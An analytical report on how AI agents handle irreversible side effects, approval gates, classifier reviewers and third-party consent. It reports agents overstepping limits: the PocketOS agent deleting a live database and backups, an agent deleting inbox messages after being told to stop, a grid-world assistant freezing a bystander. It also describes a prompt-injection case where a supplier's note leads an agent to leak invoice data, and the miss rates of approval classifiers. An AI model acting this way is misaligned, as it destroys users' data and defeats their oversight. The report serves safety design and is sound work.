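The same version requires the user and the model to share an understanding of how far the model may act on its own, including which smaller goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI proposes recording the limits in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Each record also needs a time limit, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new one.

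OpenAI gives every rule in the document a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside.

| Level of the rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any message |
| System | OpenAI only |
| Developer | A company building a product on the model, if it does so explicitly |
| User | The developer or the person using the product, explicitly |
| Guideline | The same people, even by implication, as when a request for a realistic pirate permits swearing |

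Web pages and tool outputs have no authority, so the model should not follow a website's instruction to ignore side effects. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction under the 2025 version. That tie-break is reasonable for a chatbot, but it depends on inaction being safe, which may not be true for the agents at the clinic and the server room.

### From root to user level

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec placed the side-effects principle at root level. The version published on 29 October 2026 moved it to user level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's change log entry. He reports that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model he consulted, the move makes no functional difference given what users could already do, but he regrets it anyway.

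The view that little changed has some merit. The old principle applied only within the limits that the user and the model had agreed on, so a user could already authorise an irreversible act by widening those limits. OpenAI had also never treated the principle as an absolute prohibition. In March 2026, its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described the principle as a "decision rubric", a list of considerations to balance against finishing the job quickly and well. OpenAI reserves root level mostly for prohibitions, so a rubric does not fit well there.

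Still, the principle's level matters for people who are not in the conversation. A user can now waive the principle itself, for example by telling an agent to ignore side effects and just finish the job, but the principle had also protected other people, who may be the ones harmed. A developer can waive it too, and end users often can't see a developer's instructions. Someone using a calendar product might not know that its maker had told the agent never to hesitate over a deletion.

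The waiver has to be explicit, so an agent should not infer from a user's impatience that the user no longer cares about backups. Other parts of the new version also limit the damage. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI asks its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected. Mowshowitz notes that root rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private information and not breaking the law, and that a model may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. A user's waiver should therefore not permit an agent to leak a colleague's hospital appointment.

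OpenAI kept one rule about side effects at root level. A model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. The 2025 version explained that developers can measure safety properly only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that deletes files when it suspects a test would also delete real files when it was wrong. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and suggests it should cover all effects.

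The rule is well suited to failures like the one at PocketOS, in which an agent treats a live system as disposable. But its exception for explicit instructions leaves a gap. A developer may truthfully tell an agent that it is working in a test environment, as the PocketOS agent was, while a stray access token also lets it reach the live system. A developer who tells an agent that its actions have no real effects should therefore name the systems this covers, and the agent should treat every other system it can reach as real.

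Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in German, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In its March post, OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the document, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or miss rare situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Researchers have begun to test how often models cause irreversible damage in practice.

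### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers much of the same ground as the Model Spec but relies less on levels of authority. When an action might do harm, Claude should weigh, among other things, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it and how many people it would affect. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes without instructions than for actions someone requested, so a deletion that nobody asked for needs more justification than the same deletion on request.

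Anthropic acknowledges that stopping to wait for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing with other work in the meantime. It also asks Claude to be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, because that is usually when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is the same as the economists' argument that the downside of waiting is similar at every step, but the information gained is most valuable just before a step that nobody can take back.

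The constitution also has a counterpart to OpenAI's rule about apparent tests. Anthropic tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and to think about what would be at stake if the situation were real. OpenAI's rule is easier to check because it names a default and a single exception, but Anthropic's also covers an agent that persuades itself that an obstacle it meets was not meant for it.

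Anthropic sets a short list of hard constraints for Claude, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always satisfy all of them by declining to act, though Anthropic adds that declining has downsides of its own. Anthropic also says Claude should never fail to refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the company deploying it prefers. Deleting a live database is not on the list of hard constraints, so Anthropic leaves that decision to Claude's judgement.

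### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two companies are closer on side effects than this suggests, because OpenAI's rubric also requires judgement and Anthropic also has hard constraints. They disagree more about what should guide a model when its instructions don't cover a situation.

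The argument for rules is that they let people outside the model check its behavior and debate its limits. If a rule forbids deleting a storage volume without checking its contents, a reviewer can tell from the log whether the agent broke it, whereas a reviewer of an agent that was only told to be careful has to argue about what "careful" means. OpenAI adds in its March post that intelligence cannot settle questions of value. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide where all the limits lie, and people would have no way to debate them. OpenAI expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more capable and more widely used. Rules also make an agent harder to sway. An agent that judges every case on its merits has to take each new argument seriously, including those written by an attacker. The 2025 Model Spec tells the model not to let arguments such as a claim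 that thousands of people will die unless it breaks a rule change how it reads higher-level rules.

The first argument for judgement is that nobody can write down every act an agent should avoid, as the gap in the PocketOS agent's rule about Git commands showed. A rule can also do harm in circumstances its author did not foresee, as a ban on unapproved messages would at the clinic. Anthropic also worries that a model trained to follow a rule even where it plainly serves nobody may come to see itself as something that protects itself first and people second, and carry that lesson into other situations. OpenAI accepts part of this case. It agrees that explicit rules will not cover everything that matters, and lists avoiding bad surprises among the broader skills that models will need. In October 2026, OpenAI asked for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, provided the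 model remains faithful to human intent and oversight, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Whether an agent should follow a fixed rule or use its judgement should depend largely on how much damage a mistake can do. Take 100 irreversible actions with the numbers from the email example, but suppose only five would draw an objection. Under a fixed rule, the agent waits every time. It gains 10 on each of the 95 other actions and loses 1 for each of the 100 delays, for a total of 850. An agent that uses its judgement waits on only 20 actions and catches four of the five objections. It gains the same 950, loses 20 to delays and a net 30 on the action it misjudged, and does better than the rule with a total of 900. If an objection meant a loss of 400 instead of 40, the same agent would total only 540, far less than under the rule. The two approaches are equal when the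 loss is 90.

Fixed rules make sense for a small set of acts that can cause very large losses, such as deleting live data and its backups, changing who can access a system or publishing private records. Judgement suits the many other, ordinary actions, where constant delays would do more harm than occasional mistakes. Anthropic gives similar reasons in its constitution, favouring firm rules where errors are severe, where the model's judgement may not be robust or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

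A rule given only as text depends on the model recognising when it applies, which the PocketOS agent apparently failed to do. For the worst actions, the operator can enforce the rule in the program that sits between the agent and its tools, so that it applies whatever the agent believes it is deleting.

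## Asking the user for approval

An approval gate is a point where a program holds an agent's tool call until a person allows it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval gates in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined.

### From the proposal to the answer

When the agent proposes a call, such as deleting a folder, the program compares it with the operator's rules. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read files and edit a chosen folder without asking. If a call reaches outside this area, called a sandbox, the program asks the user to allow or refuse it before it runs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer a third option, in which a person changes the call's details or adds information before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). After a refusal, the agent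 can stop or look for another way to do the job.

An approval should cover only the call the user saw. If the agent changes the file or the recipient afterwards, the program has to ask again.

### What the request has to state

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of a request matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless on its own.

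Eighty volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each version of the request went to 20 people.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
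| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from facts that the short description left out. The benefit of the final step is uncertain. After adjustment, its effect plausibly ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

Many real approval requests don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that requests also make clear whether the user can reverse the action.

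An adequate request at PocketOS might have read: "Delete this storage volume? It holds the live database and its backups. You cannot restore it yourself, and your newest other copy is three months old. You can instead supply a working test login or stop here." This request states the action, its target, what the user cannot undo, and the other options. Hossain and colleagues did not test the last two, but without them Crane could not have known what he was risking or what else he could choose.

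The facts in an approval request would have to come from the hosting company's records, because an agent that mistook the volume for test data would have told the user the action was safe. Hossain and colleagues build their requests from a log of the agent's calls and ignore the agent's description of what it is doing. In a separate test, their software detected 89% of 120 violations, so a user would see no sign of about one in ten.

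### From approving to monitoring

Many users stop approving each action individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

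Anthropic found a similar pattern on its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action. The Decoder is more skeptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

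Monitoring comes too late for an irreversible act that takes seconds. A user who glances at the agent every five minutes would have had about a 3% chance of looking during the nine-second PocketOS deletion, and would still have had to understand the call and stop it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states that a person who arrives after the change is not a meaningful control. Even a user who is watching may be unable to stop the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

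Anthropic's argument is sound for most coding work, which people can test and reverse before anyone else depends on it. But it doesn't justify dropping the approval step for the small share of tool calls that are irreversible, and a user who turns on full automatic approval drops it for those too.

### How closely people read requests

A gate also fails if people approve requests without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

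Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. Low stakes alone would not explain why testers refused less often as the session went on.

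Yan's participants did better. These 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Those who had to approve or refuse every action approved 40% of the seven, and 35% approved the deletion. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, and they should have refused more than a third of the requests, compared with half in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Real agents propose harmful actions far less often, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to what happens late in a working day.

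Security researchers found the same problem long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues summarise work from 2010 to 2013, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. The work also found that people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate, and that the effect of a warning depended heavily on its design.

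Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files the user had turned on automatic approval. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Letting a classifier answer

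In 2026, developers began to use a second model to answer most approval requests. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August. Reading files and editing the project skip the check. For other calls, the second model, a classifier, receives the user's messages and the proposed calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve, or the tools' outputs, where attackers can hide instructions. A quick check flags doubtful calls, and a slower one reasons about them. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

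OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 reached outside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720. The reviewer refused seven, and the agent found another way in four of those cases, so only three of the 720 went to a user.

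The developers measured much lower error rates in their own tests than Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in an independent test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

| Classifier and test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of overreach, 10,000 ordinary calls (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
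| Claude Code: the commands from the tester experiment (Anthropic) | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex: invented cases of overreach, real requests (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| Codex (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | 31% |

The tests measured different things. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used vague requests, such as one to delete old files for a range of tickets, with no owner specified. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs, so the classifier had no access to them.

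Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. On the same actions, misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and needless blocks fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. These results are a best case, because the statements contained the rules the researchers used to judge the actions. Still, writing one such sentence takes a user less effort than answering dozens of approval requests.

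A stronger model was not a reliable substitute. It did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give second-stage verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

Anthropic traces most of the misses it examined to uncertainty about consent. The classifier usually recognised the danger but accepted a vague instruction as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history.

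Wang and colleagues argue that no model can supply intentions the user never expressed, and that hidden instructions can mislead both the agent and the model checking it. The developer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic's testers let 86% through, which favours the classifier for routine commands. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

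### How many requests a day

The more approval requests a user receives, the less attention each can get. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of about ten actions each, or about 40 actions in total. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28 million tool calls by coding agents, gives a similar average of 45.6. Suppose an agent completes ten 40-call sessions in four hours of use a day, making 400 calls. Suppose also that 22% of the calls need approval, as in the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, and that 0.8% are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its API.

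| Approach | Requests a day |
|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 400 |
| Ask before any call that is not harmless or exactly restorable | 87 |
| Ask before leaving the sandbox, at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot | 29 |
| Ask only before irreversible acts | 3 |
| Stage the other 84 and review them hourly | 4 batches of 21, plus 3 single requests |
| Pre-approve 80% of the other 84 within a budget | 20 |
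| Require two people for each irreversible act | 6, three for each person |
| Delay the other 84 and let the user cancel | 3, plus 84 notices |
| Let a classifier answer, at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot | About 1 every eight days |

These are rough estimates, because the shares come from different agents. The best version that Hossain and colleagues tested had a median time of 33 seconds per request. At that rate, 87 requests would take 48 minutes, and three would take less than two minutes.

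Users are therefore most likely to read each request carefully if the agent asks only about irreversible acts. But this approach depends on correct labels, and it helps less outside coding. If one call in ten is an email to a customer, the user would still get 40 requests a day.

Batches reduce interruptions but not the number of decisions. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, imagines a recruiting agent that leaves 17 drafts, calendar entries and record changes for review, while a file deletion waits for separate approval. miclchen estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes, and that the day's four batches would take 8 to 21 minutes. Nobody has measured how many errors people catch at that speed, and a button that approves everything at once makes it easy to skim. Approving a high-level plan isn't enough either, because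 the approver cannot catch an error in the details of a call (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

Budgets work only if people commit to them. One group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so on average they still had to answer requests about 10.9 of the 13 actions the rules covered. At that rate, the agent in the table would make 73 requests a day instead of 20. The group also approved 67% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, compared with 40% for people who answered every request. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but it gives no sign that writing rules makes people stricter. With a fixed limit, like the online shop's daily refund budget, the agent doesn't have to ask until the money runs out.

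A second approver helps most when both people read carefully. If each independently catches 60% of harmful requests, as Yan's participants did when asked about everything, the pair catches 84%, but if each catches 13.6%, the pair catches only 25%. The pair would catch fewer if each person assumed the other had checked. The figures for pairs are calculated, because these studies tested only single approvers.

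*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a forced delay for medium-risk actions, with a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. A user who checks every five minutes would see only one notice in ten in time to cancel. An hour's delay would be more useful for a routine email, though not for an urgent one.

An operator could sensibly combine a clear statement of scope at the start, a classifier for ordinary calls, and a full approval request for each irreversible action. The operator could reserve two-person approval for actions such as deleting live data, where avoiding a mistake would justify the extra wait. The right level of review also depends on whose work is at stake. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai lets the classifier handle all of his own coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the work touches other teams, though his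 approval still doesn't replace theirs.

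## Getting consent from other people affected

A user can approve an action whose harm falls entirely on other people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the person an agent works for cannot consent on behalf of colleagues, relatives, visitors or bystanders. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this problem "asymmetric consent". OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their own accounts and chat channels. An employee may break no access rule by connecting it to a shared workspace, but it can then combine colleagues' messages, schedules and information about their working relationships, and they may not know it is there.

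Suppose a residents' association has kept a shared folder for twenty years, with minutes, flood reports, complaints about noise and parking, phone numbers and photos of street parties. Every resident can read it. The secretary asks an agent to turn the folder into a public website that anyone can search by address. Two hundred people, some of whom have moved away, appear in the records. One entry mentions that a carer visits a resident twice a day, and another that a household is away every August. Strangers and search engines could copy the site within hours, so nobody could reliably take the information back, even though the agent would have deleted nothing.

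### What makes consent valid

Consent permits an act that would otherwise violate someone's rights. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, the person must be capable of making the decision, agree voluntarily, and understand what they are authorising. Medicine adopted similar requirements during the twentieth century. They replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes.

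Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand to give consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that disclosure is mainly meant to stop whoever is asking for consent from controlling the decision by manipulating information, which they class as a form of fraud. On their view, consent can be valid even if the person did not take in everything they were told. The secretary would have to disclose that search engines will index the site, but a resident who doesn't know how indexing works could still consent, provided they understand that strangers will be able to read their entry.

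Agreement is voluntary only if the person could have refused. A resident who is told that the site will go live whatever anyone thinks has no choice. The request also has to come before the act, because permission given afterwards cannot have influenced the decision. A resident who says a week after publication that they don't mind may be forgiving the secretary or accepting what can't be undone.

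Silence can count as consent, but only under strict conditions. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for next week's board meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, it must be perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person must know this and have a definite and reasonable period for objecting. In a passage that Ward quotes in *Consent and Voting*, Simmons also requires that dissent be reasonably easy and that its consequences not be extremely detrimental to the person.

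Silence after a change usually fails these conditions. A former resident who has never heard of the website has had no time to object, and a current resident may keep quiet because complaining would draw attention to the entry. Joseph Raz's definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, adds the condition that people must believe that what they do, or don't do, will change what someone else is allowed to do. A neighbour who uses the new site to look up a meeting date doesn't believe this, so even using the site is not consent to it. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* concludes that the conditions for citizens' tacit consent to government are met only in unusual cases.

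### Who can stop the publication

The association could involve the 200 people in several ways, which differ mainly in who can stop the website and what happens if people don't reply.

| Mechanism | Who can stop publication | If someone doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a waiting period | Only the secretary, who may ignore objections | Their records go online |
| Opt-in | Each person, for their own records | Their records stay private |
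| Opt-out | Each person who sees the notice and answers it | Their records go online |
| Veto for those most affected | Any one of them, for the whole site | The site goes ahead |
| Representatives | A majority of the committee | The committee decides for them |
| Reversal or compensation | Nobody | Their records go online |

Giving notice is worthwhile because someone may point out a problem the secretary had not thought of. But the notice reaches only people whose addresses the association still has, and it gives them no power unless the secretary has promised to act on what they say.

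The choice between opt-in and opt-out depends on how many people each would wrongly expose or leave out, and how bad each error is. Suppose 180 of the 200 people would be happy with publication and 20 would object if they understood it. Suppose also that 60% of each group read the notice and half of those reply. Under opt-in, the site includes 54 willing people and leaves out 126. Under opt-out, only six of the 20 objectors remove themselves, so the site exposes 14 people against their wishes. Opt-in is better if wrongly exposing someone is more than nine times as bad as wrongly leaving someone out. That is plausible for the carer's visits but not for the name of the 2011 cake competition winner.

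Both rules work poorly for records about more than one person. A complaint about a barking dog names the complainant and the dog's owner, and neither can consent for the other. Opting out can also reveal something, since a blank space at number 14 on an otherwise complete map suggests that the residents have something to hide.

A veto protects the person with the carer, whom a majority could easily outvote. But the association first has to work out who is most affected, and people may have to reveal the sensitive fact to prove they qualify. Someone with a veto can also use it to bargain over something unrelated, such as a disputed parking space.

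Representatives can study the proposal more closely than 200 busy people will. They fail when their interests differ from those of the people they represent. A committee of homeowners who have lived there for decades may overlook tenants and will probably overlook people who have moved away.

A right to reversal or compensation doesn't give people a say beforehand, and they can use it only if they find out what happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents on agents. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action, and it was a general design proposal, not an account of a working agent. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. Even so, someone who never used the agent is unlikely to know which action to complain about or to whom.

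The neighbourhood association's secretary could sort the records instead of applying one rule to all of them. Flood dates and meeting agendas that identify nobody can go online after a notice. An entry about one household needs that household's opt-in, and an entry that names several people needs agreement from each. Anything about a person the association can't reach stays private. The committee can decide on the site's design and run a removal service, which it will still need for correcting mistakes. The agent can do most of the sorting, but it should leave the folder's existing access settings alone until people have replied.

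### Agents that weigh other people's prospects

Researchers have also tried to build concern for others into the agent's reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, consider an agent that acts first and leaves the world to others, like a robot cook in a shared student kitchen. Its reward works like the formula for beliefs described earlier, but without the term for what people have observed. On its last step the agent receives

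α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where r is its ordinary reward and F measures how good the state it leaves behind, s′, is for whoever comes next. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients.

The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it works with a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s) is the total reward that somebody can expect from state s onwards. Alamdari and colleagues offer three versions of F:

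- the average, Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- the worst case, which is the lowest V(s′) of any V that is possible at all
- losses only, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state before the agent acted

Suppose the website would improve the prospects of 199 people by 1 each and worsen those of one person by 50, that everyone starts at 0, and that the agent earns 1 for publishing. With both weights and γ at 1, the average version adds 0.745, so the agent publishes. The worst-case version subtracts 50, so it doesn't. The losses-only version subtracts 0.25, because the loss is averaged over 200 people, so the agent publishes unless α₂ is raised above 4. The formula and weight therefore determine whether one person's harm can be outweighed, and the person harmed has no part in choosing them.

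The kitchen tests compared this agent with one that had no concern for others and one that assumed it would also be the next cook. The latter approach was adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks. The table shows how many extra steps each agent took, then how many extra steps the next cook needed.

| Situation | No concern for others | Assumes the next cook is itself | Considers the actual next cook |
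|---|---|---|---|
| The fridge is open and food will spoil | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanuts are on the surfaces and the next cook is allergic | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| The salt is out and the next cook is short | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The agent that imagined itself as the next cook cleaned up the peanuts but did not disinfect, because it has no allergy. It put the salt on the top shelf because it could reach that shelf. An agent that plans around its own abilities will miss harm to people who differ from it, and a language model's guess about a "typical resident" could go wrong in the same way. The agent in these tests had correct information about the next cook, which is the hardest thing to get in practice.

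An agent that gives even a small weight to another agent's score can help it a lot. In *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, two agents need the same key to make a box. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it takes one more step to return the key, it scores −25 and the second scores −33. The first agent therefore returns the key once it weights the second's score at more than one ninetieth of its own. At a weight above 1, it waits and lets the second agent go first, which roughly swaps their scores but leaves the total at −58. In the 2022 paper, raising the weight further eventually made the pair worse off on average, because the first agent carried materials that the second could have fetched as easily.

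People who differ from the majority may still lose out unless the weight α₂ is high. In another test, the agent has to leave a mail-room key where five others might look for it. With α₂ at 1, it uses the nearest room, which only two of them can enter. At 5, it uses a room open to four. It walks to the common area, where the fifth person can also get the key, only when α₂ is 25.

The garden example shows how consideration differs from consent. Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks across her flowers, which lie on the shortest route to an exit. The agent tramples them if it gives Alice no weight, and walks around them if it gives her a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces another person, Bob, to take the longer way. The agent does this without asking Alice whether she wants a fence or Bob whether he minds.

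*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to whoever would end up worse off, or letting a group's members vote on what the group values. Voting would bring actual people into the decision. However, a wrong list of value functions can still lead the agent to do harm, and there is no agreed way to compare different people's gains and losses. If the final penalty is large enough, the agent may also have a reason never to finish. *Be Considerate* rules this out only under certain conditions, including that every step has a negative reward.

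### What bystanders lose

An agent may not know what bystanders want, but it may be able to measure how much control they have. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a quantity called empowerment, which is the amount of information a person's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later. If someone picks at random among four moves and each leads to a different place, their empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If an assistant holds them still, it is 0. A bystander is disempowered if

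D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

is above 0, where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over time with later steps counting for less. The reference is an assistant that acts at random.

This can detect harms that reachability misses. If a manager's assistant books a meeting room every morning, the room may still be reachable in principle, but the rest of the team no longer has any influence over who uses it.

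The researchers generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and boxes that block the way. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of worlds in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's control | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
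| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody told the assistants to harm the bystander. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. In some worlds the bystander started off trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so this result also depends on the baseline.

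In a further test, the assistant gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's control. Across 106 worlds where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, equal weighting increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The method also requires knowing what actions each bystander can take, which is feasible on a grid of 25 squares but hard for 200 people with unknown plans. A resident could also lose privacy without losing any control as measured here.

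### Asking which features may change

An agent can ask what it may change instead of guessing. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows that some features are free to change and others are locked, and it treats the rest as locked until the user says otherwise.

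Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which ones matter. It finds its best plan assuming it may change all the unknown features. It then rules out changing the features this plan would change, finds the next-best plan, and continues until no new features appear. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes move one of two boxes or open a door. A third box and another door lie on no route the robot would choose, so it never asks about them. By reusing earlier results, it avoids planning for 11 of the 16 combinations of the four features that matter.

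If the agent may ask about only k features at once, it chooses the question with the smallest possible regret:

MR(q) = max [V(π′) − V(best safe plan after asking q)]

Here q is the set of features the agent asks about, V is the value of a plan, and π′ is any plan that changes at most k unknown features. For each π′, the regret is the value the agent loses by asking about q instead of the changes π′ needs, assuming the user would have allowed exactly those changes.

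Suppose the website is worth 2 to the secretary with no personal records, 10 with photographs, 7 with names and 5 with a map of households, and that the agent can ask about only one of these additions. If it asks about photographs, the worst case is that they are forbidden but names would have been allowed, for a regret of 7 − 2 = 5. If it asks about names or the map, the worst case is that the addition is forbidden but photographs would have been allowed, for a regret of 10 − 2 = 8. The agent should ask about photographs because that gives the smallest worst-case regret.

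Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated offices with ten carpets each. It found the best question in every case they could check by exhaustive search, and took much less time than the search. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when many features mattered and the robot could ask about only a few of them. A later paper, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

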